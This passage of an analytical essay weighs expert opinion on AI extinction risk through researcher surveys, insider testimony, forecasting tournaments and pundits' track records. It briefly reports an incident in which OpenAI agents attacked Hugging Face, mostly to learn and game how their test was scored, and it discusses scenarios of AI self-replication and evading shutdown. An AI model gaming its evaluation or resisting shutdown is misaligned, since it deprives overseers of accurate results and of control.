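| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
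| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |

Answers tended to fall into two clusters. In the one Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people expected AIs to be tools without goals and thought that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation and thought that researchers should be concerned. Many individuals hold a mixture of these views.

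The most quotable result is that 77% of respondents (78% in Field's abstract) agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. It shows less agreement than it seems to, because 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They could do so consistently, since someone can want researchers to think about a catastrophe without expecting it to happen.

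The abstract also says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results those 21% knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and 63% (70% among academics) had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

People who knew these ideas tended to be more worried, but only slightly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew that term, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

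A handful of safety researchers may account for much of that gap. Every average Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that there were seven of them. Their average for the off-switch statement was 1.29 out of 5, too low for any of the seven to have agreed with it. About 87 people reached the last part of the survey. If 23% of them knew the term "scalable oversight", as in the whole sample, that is 20 people, of whom three agreed. If all seven safety researchers were among those 20, removing them leaves three in 13 who agreed, or 23%. The gap then falls from 26 percentage points to 18, and one of the two groups being compared has only 13 people.

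### Whether unfamiliarity makes people calm

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. But people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about the danger. Suppose that 100 researchers are worried and 100 are not, and that 40 of the worried and 15 of the unworried read the safety literature. If the reading changes nobody's mind, 73% of the readers are worried, compared with 41% of the non-readers.

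*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard, taken before the event began. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The surveys also differed in wording and timing, but the tenfold gap suggests that worried people were much more likely to attend.

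A third possibility is that some people get the vocabulary and the worry from the same place. Someone who joins a safety fellowship learns what "scalable oversight" means and makes friends who fear AI, and her worry may come more from the friends than from learning the term.

Field's reading exercise is the only part of the survey that tests cause and effect. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the AI textbook author Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could easily have been due to chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the *Wired* article did. This gives no support to the idea that AI researchers are calm because they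 haven't heard the arguments, but the test was weak, with about 20 people per passage and less than five minutes' reading.

The survey tested knowledge of terms, which is different from knowledge of ideas. Half the respondents expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation, so some of them must have encountered the idea behind instrumental convergence, or thought of it themselves, without knowing the term. The most concerned respondents, meanwhile, knew slightly less about machine learning, so a critic could say that they are worried because they don't know how the systems work.

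Both causes probably operate, and the survey can't show which is stronger. It does show how to weigh an AI researcher's opinion when we don't know what she has read. Her view on whether present methods will lead to very capable systems is well informed. But if she has never thought about why such a system might resist correction, neither her calm nor her worry reflects a judgment on that step of the argument.

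### How wording changes the count

People have used surveys of AI researchers to argue about AI risk for at least a decade. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that the experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. He had asked 193 fellows of the field's main American association when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, and 80 replied. None said within ten years, 7.5% said in ten to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5% of respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

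Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years", which put one of the most prominent people warning about AI among the 92.5% who supposedly saw no threat.

Dafoe and Russell preferred an earlier survey that Bostrom had helped run. They wrote that more than half of its respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. That total favors their side in the same way, because an outcome can be bad on balance without anybody dying.

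The largest recent survey comes from AI Impacts, which questioned researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 18.3% on average, with a median of 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

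Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents put the chance of doom at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so a layperson has no consensus to trust.

The low response rate adds some uncertainty. If researchers who gave at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others, they make up about 34% of the people invited rather than 51%. If they were half as likely, they make up 68%. Even at the lower figure, a third of published researchers see a substantial danger. The leader of all four surveys complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

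A different objection is that the question suggests the answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises this objection to the 2023 survey, which asked researchers for a probability of extinction or something equally bad. Another study, which Portfolio also describes, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a person can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and still worry more about fraud this year. But a journalist who wanted to show that researchers do or don't fear extinction would quote whichever study supported that claim.

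The same respondents can also give very different dates for what sounds like the same event. They gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance that machines will be able to take over every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Researchers also don't agree on what "AGI" means, and 22.3% of the 103 researchers in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* think it already exists.

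The meaning of "catastrophe" also needs checking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, of 272 AI experts. They judged that if nothing is done differently, 18 of 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's examples of such an outcome were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

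A reader can't take the 10% figure as the profession's considered judgment of the core argument, because Field drew most of his sample from the same kind of conference authors, and most of them knew little or nothing of the term "instrumental convergence". But the AI Impacts survey does rule out the claim that only a few outsiders take the danger seriously.

### The people who build the systems

The surveys probably miss many of the people who know the newest systems best. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. Newspapers featured many such people in the autumn of 2026.

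Jacob Coxon, 27, spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. In September he resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which aims to make its systems pursue the goals people intend. He backed Coxon within minutes and put the chance of extinction in the next decade above 10%. Hinton called that figure not unreasonable. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

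Other insiders gave higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70%. Irving gave no date in the statement it cites. Williams meant within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Because their terms differ, these figures can't be averaged or even ranked. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the time frame of Hubinger's estimate from "within the next decade", as the article has it, to "this decade", which had only a few years left.

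Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, was dismayed that so few journalists asked why these people's opinions should carry authority. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, the media believe people in the industry whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and put critics in a "sceptics box". She wants many more kinds of expertise. Ball adds the example of Hinton, who suspects that today's AI is conscious, a view shared by very few of the cognitive scientists who study consciousness.

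Ball and Bender are right that building a system does not make someone an authority on minds, weapons or governments. But builders have two rows in the table at the start of this section. They also have access nobody else has. They see models months before release, and they were the first to learn what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. Bender's demand for more kinds of expertise applies to critics too, since a linguist has no special knowledge of whether an AI could break into a power grid.

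Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues said in private and how the two companies set their priorities, because he could observe both. He has no such advantage on how an AI would kill everyone, which he inferred. The BBC interviewed people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some people sent it replies such as "Lol", but according to the Albanian site Mesazhi, a former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the alarm was exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Coxon had mentioned agents making biological weapons without explaining how.

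These interviews refute Coxon's phrase about "the people building AI" if he meant all of them. They are weaker evidence that the danger is small. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths, but the core argument needs only a fair chance that they would. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind, said AI workers had not woken up last week thinking that AI would kill everyone, because people had discussed the idea for years. He was criticizing the news coverage, and he has just founded an AI safety research company.

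The opposite sample came from Palisade Research, a non-profit that shares Coxon's general view. It published interviews with 12 current and former staff of the three leading laboratories, several of whom spoke openly of extinction. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits the sample is unrepresentative. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Neither these interviews nor the BBC's can show what share of insiders are afraid.

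OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the mission of developing AI without a catastrophe, and Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* points out that this attracted many employees who share it. If Hubinger feared AI before he joined Anthropic, his fear did not come from its unreleased models. A reader would learn more from an insider who arrived unworried and could say which result changed his mind.

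Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar demand of anybody who offers a probability. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they ask whether readers would take them seriously if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Readers would ask for evidence, since probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". The comparison is a little unfair to Hubinger, because he has direct experience of the systems in question and nobody has any of aliens. But he could meet the demand by describing what he has seen, which "more than 10%" doesn't do.

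### What a motive does to testimony

Jensen Huang, who dismisses the danger, would sell fewer chips if governments restricted large models. How much less should his reassurance count? Suppose that a speaker with nothing at stake calls AI safe 80% of the time if the danger is small and 20% of the time if it is large. His reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now give him a stake in reassuring people, strong enough that he reassures them on half of the occasions when he would otherwise have warned them. The ratio becomes

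(0.8 + 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.5

A warning from the same speaker keeps its full weight. He now gives one 10% of the time if the danger is small and 40% of the time if it is large, so a warning still favours a large danger by 4 to 1. A motive therefore lowers the weight of a statement only if the speaker gains by making it, and only to the extent that the motive changes how often he makes it. If Huang sincerely thinks the danger is small and would say so whatever he was paid, his fortune should make no difference, but a listener seldom knows whether that is the case.

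The discount is harder to apply to the laboratories, because it is unclear whether their interests lead them to exaggerate the risk or play it down. Ng accuses them of marketing through fear. Coxon accuses them of the reverse, writing that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express their fear in private. If fear were mainly marketing, we would expect them to express more of it in public than in private. Coxon's report is therefore evidence against the marketing theory, though it comes from one man in the middle of a quarrel with his employers.

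Individual staff also have mixed motives. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious because a laboratory pays her, SMARTmania reports. Her colleague Neel Nanda, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. He may well be right, but the belief is convenient for anyone in his job, because it implies that the danger is real and that their work helps to reduce it.

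People outside the AI companies have something at stake too. Safety organisations raise money from donors who fear AI. Bender and Narayanan have each co-written a book against AI hype, and LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to today's language models. Someone who discounts claims for self-interest only when they come from the other side will end up more confident of what she already believed.

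An industry can get the testimony it wants by finding people who sincerely hold a useful opinion and paying to publicize it. Ballantyne recounts that makers of vitamin C tablets funded Pauling's campaign, but they had no need to corrupt him, because he already believed in the vitamin. When Coxon says that his colleagues are sincere, he answers the charge of lying, but a listener still has to ask why she is hearing from these people and not from others.

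None of this refutes an argument. Pauling was wrong because high doses of vitamin C didn't do what he claimed, not because of the manufacturers' money.

A speaker's motive matters when a premise depends on their word. Outsiders couldn't check why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had obvious reasons to prefer some explanations to others. It invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to find out how their test was scored and game it. Their findings deserve more trust than OpenAI's account alone would, although OpenAI chose the investigators.

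More than 100 people who work in AI have signed a letter asking for outside evaluators who are "meaningfully independent" of the companies, Mesazhi reports. Anthropic has said that its evaluators will come from Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Few readers can judge the technical work of such evaluators, but readers can find out who pays the evaluators and whether they may publish findings that the company dislikes.

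## Track records and structured exchanges between the camps

Readers who can't judge an evaluator's technical work can still check whether the evaluator's predictions came true. Goldman thought such a record might be a novice's best way to judge an expert. The largest record relevant to AI risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Its researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered work on superforecasters, people who have proven accurate on questions that resolve within about two years. The institute has also twice brought the two camps together to argue and recorded whether their estimates changed.

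### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and related subjects. They forecast threats to humanity up to 2100, along with dozens of nearer events, and discussed their reasons in teams. Because the longest-range forecasts could not be scored for decades, the organizers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

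The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives the median estimates for all causes combined. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median estimates for AI alone, for which the specialists are the AI experts.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
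| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction was eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, even though participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments.

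Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for comments on a forecast, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning, and said he never felt connected to his team of mostly anonymous usernames. Another would have preferred calls to comment threads. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Of the specialists, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

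### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. As individuals, forecasters in neither group beat a simple rule that nothing would change or one that current trends would continue.

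Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
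| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A reader can compare the two groups like two hypotheses, by the probability each gave to the actual results. The specialists gave the MATH result 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for all four results multiply to about 65. But the four results largely share one cause, which is that language models improved faster than most people expected. The evidence for the specialists is therefore closer to that from a single result, a ratio between 2 and 4.

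The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. The specialists were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. In both fields, specialists expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Some of the AI specialists' success may therefore reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect fast progress in their own field.

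The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May of that year. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the specialists, predicting Olympiad gold in 2035 rather than 2030. The questions differ, but the superforecasters no longer seem to expect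 slower progress.

### Two months of argument

In *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander suspected that many people in the tournament had barely encountered the case for AI risk before. He doubted that even a clever person could absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute had already tested this in a second project, held in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

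The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were safety researchers and other people who knew AI well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a former critic, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

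The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments explain little of that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

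Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, the sceptics listed instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on developers to hurry among the best arguments for worry. The concerned participants listed the number of things that would have to go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of direct evidence among the best arguments against worry. Each list closely resembled the arguments the other side had given for its own view. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their findings but strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, because the researchers themselves compared the lists and did not ask participants during the project whether the other side had understood them, and some participants complained that it hadn't.

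This still counts against believers' claim that informed people stop being sceptical. These sceptics were paid to study the case, did so for longer than the believers spent on the project, and barely changed their views. The exchange counts equally against critics who think believers have never talked to a thoughtful sceptic. But the institute had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already taken part in one tournament without being persuaded. Undecided people might have moved more.

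### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning events, usually before 2030, whose occurrence or absence would change people's estimates. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of the questions and spent about an hour on each of four. A good crux must be reasonably likely to happen and make a real difference if it does. The table gives the median answers for some of the more revealing questions. The "risk" columns show the estimated probability of existential catastrophe, first if the event happens and then if it doesn't.

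| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Risk, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Risk, concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
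| The US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 80% | 21% / 21% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row need not describe any one person's views.)

The first question did most to bring the camps together, though not by much. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so they would be about 30 points apart. If evaluators didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would be about 19 points. Combining the two participants' forecasts gives a 22% chance of the finding, so the expected gap is

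0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

That is about one point less than the present 22.7. Most of the expected convergence comes from believers growing calmer if nothing happens. Sceptics would become much more worried if something did, but they think that very unlikely. Carlsmith's limit on predictable updating implies that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever putting it at 1%.

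For each group, the most informative question about the period before 2030 was whether its own people would change their minds. If the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change theirs. One sceptic said he saw little reason to follow these researchers because they think very differently from him and had not convinced him so far. The two camps therefore disagree about whom to trust as well as about AI, and neither can settle the disagreement by citing its own authorities.

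Most of the questions are still open in October 2026, and several can't close early because they depend on surveys in 2030. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July come closest to a positive answer to the first question, but that answer requires evaluators to conclude that models can acquire resources, replicate themselves in the wild and evade deactivation there. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked how much that demands. Starting a new copy when somebody shuts one down might be enough, or an AI might have to break into secure private computing clusters, which is far harder. Two of the five researchers in the second question, Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, were still publicly worried this autumn.

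The answers may not be very stable. On a quick forecast, the concerned participants said that two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise their estimate to 37%. When they spent an hour on a similar question, the median answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. They also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because of policy news.

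### Where the two groups agreed

The gap narrowed when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The next table shows the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad on average.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in that time | 70% | 60% |

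A critic who puts the chance of extinction this century at one in a thousand may still expect AI to go badly wrong eventually. Many of the sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said 1% would be a high risk.

The groups also agreed about capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' final estimate implies a risk of about 0.13% once it exists (0.12% divided by 0.90), and the concerned participants' estimate implies about 23% (20% divided by 0.88). Convincing the sceptics that powerful AI was certain would therefore have barely changed their estimate.

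They disagreed more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics thought that the last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. They also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. That difficulty explains only part of the gap, because the sceptics still put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 at 1%, while the concerned participants put it at 32%.

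The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of existential catastrophe contributed to the disagreement. It covered extinction and a near-total collapse lasting a million years, but left out a world in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. One reader of the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than some kind of extremely bad outcome. The core argument ends with people losing control, so a critic can be right that extinction is improbable and still leave much of that argument unanswered.

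These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and asked how many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The concerned participants were thinking of what happened to large animals when a cleverer species arrived, so they asked how many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim, and two months of discussion produced little new evidence about which starting point fits AI.

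### The records of individuals

Readers see the track records of famous people more often than those of anonymous forecasters, usually because an opponent has compiled them. Ben Garfinkel, who had earlier criticised the classic arguments for AI risk, compiled Yudkowsky's record in a 2022 post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought many people gave Yudkowsky's very high risk estimates too much weight, given how his earlier forecasts had turned out.

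In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, no later than 2010, and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small group could build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he expected one small project to leap far ahead of everyone else without needing much computing power. The systems that have since come closest to what he feared were built by large companies spending enormous sums on computers.

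People who replied to Garfinkel objected that Yudkowsky was very young when he made the earliest forecasts and had since publicly disowned them. They also objected that Garfinkel had listed Yudkowsky's misses and left out his successes, above all that he took advanced AI seriously long before most experts did. The first objection is fair to Yudkowsky as a person but works less well as a defence of his judgement, because his early forecasts, like his later ones, predicted sudden disaster with great confidence. The second objection is stronger, since a list of misses doesn't show how often someone is right.

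*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is a self-assessment by the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, the scenario that Pinker attacked. They estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of their other predictions for the year to be roughly on track. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years after its publication would take about three. People who grade themselves can be lenient, but they had published dates and figures that others can check. Their error was also smaller than that of the superforecasters who expected Olympiad gold 13 years after the tournament, when it took three, although the *AI 2027* grades cover a much shorter period.

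Critics have made testable claims too. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could say that the object would move. LeCun can say that giving the right answer in words differs from understanding the physical world, but then the example no longer tests what he meant.

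Gary Marcus's record is more mixed. He published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, shortly before several years of rapid progress. In early 2024 he predicted that the year would bring no GPT-5, or a disappointing one, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. He also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI will not manage eight of ten difficult tasks, including following the plot of a new film and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Bets like this are more useful than essays like his because both sides agree on the terms before they know the result.

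### From a good record to trust

A list of a pundit's failed predictions doesn't show whether he is better than another pundit, because anyone who makes enough predictions will get some wrong. If one pundit gets 90 of 100 predictions right and another gets 60 of 100, an opponent can find five embarrassing failures by either of them, so the existence of such a list has a likelihood ratio of 1. This applies to Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's errors and Alexander's list of Pinker's, and also to lists of successes. A commenter on the tournament noticed that some of the best performers in Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that he might have noticed only because he agreed with them.

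The tournament avoids this problem because the institute chose the questions beforehand and scored everyone's answers. It then compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions, which covered the next few years, with their estimates of long-run risks such as extinction, and found correlations close to zero.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the 38 questions ranged from nuclear weapons to carbon capture, and someone who understands AI very well could lose her advantage on the other topics. Forecasters could also do well on many questions by expecting nothing to happen. Until a catastrophe occurs, this favours people who doubt that one will, but it barely tests their view. If the concerned group's 20% risk by 2100 were spread evenly over the years after 2023, the chance of no catastrophe in the first three years would be about 99.1%. With the sceptics' 0.12%, it would be almost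 100%. Three years without a catastrophe therefore favour the sceptics by only about 1.01 to 1, and by even less if the concerned group expects most of the danger later.

The specialists' better record on AI benchmarks makes their view of the next few years more credible, and it slightly weakens the case of critics such as LeCun when they argue from slow progress. But the claim that capable AI would lead to catastrophe needs separate evidence, since the two camps in the collaboration agreed about capability by 2100 and still differed more than a hundredfold on the risk. A critic who was wrong about whether a language model could do mathematics may still be right that people will keep AI under control. The most useful record would cover events that bear more directly on control, such as how often deployed systems resist correction and how often developers catch them. The 2030 questions will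 provide some of that record, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far even those results should affect trust in a forecast for 2100.

### Whether the spread makes the forecasts worthless

The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a more radical conclusion from the same disagreement. She thinks that when informed people's estimates differ this widely, the forecasts carry little information, so readers shouldn't treat any of them as knowledge about the future. The final estimates in the collaboration ranged from 0.0001% to 55%.

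The institute's own data lend her some support. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war too, which suggests that the numbers partly measure how dangerous a person finds the world in general. Members of the public also gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. Specialists and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed by the format, but nobody had measured by how much.

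The best reply to Véliz's argument is that worthless forecasts would leave the question open, which is a poor reason to feel safe. The argument therefore counts equally against citing 20% as an established fact and citing the superforecasters' 0.38% as proof that the worry is foolish.

The two camps also differed most on the chance of extinction or collapse by 2100. They largely agreed that very capable AI would arrive this century, and they put the chance of a severe outcome within a thousand years at 30% and 40%. Because participants were chosen for their disagreement, this agreement is harder to dismiss as noise, although no one has shown that anybody can forecast a thousand years ahead.
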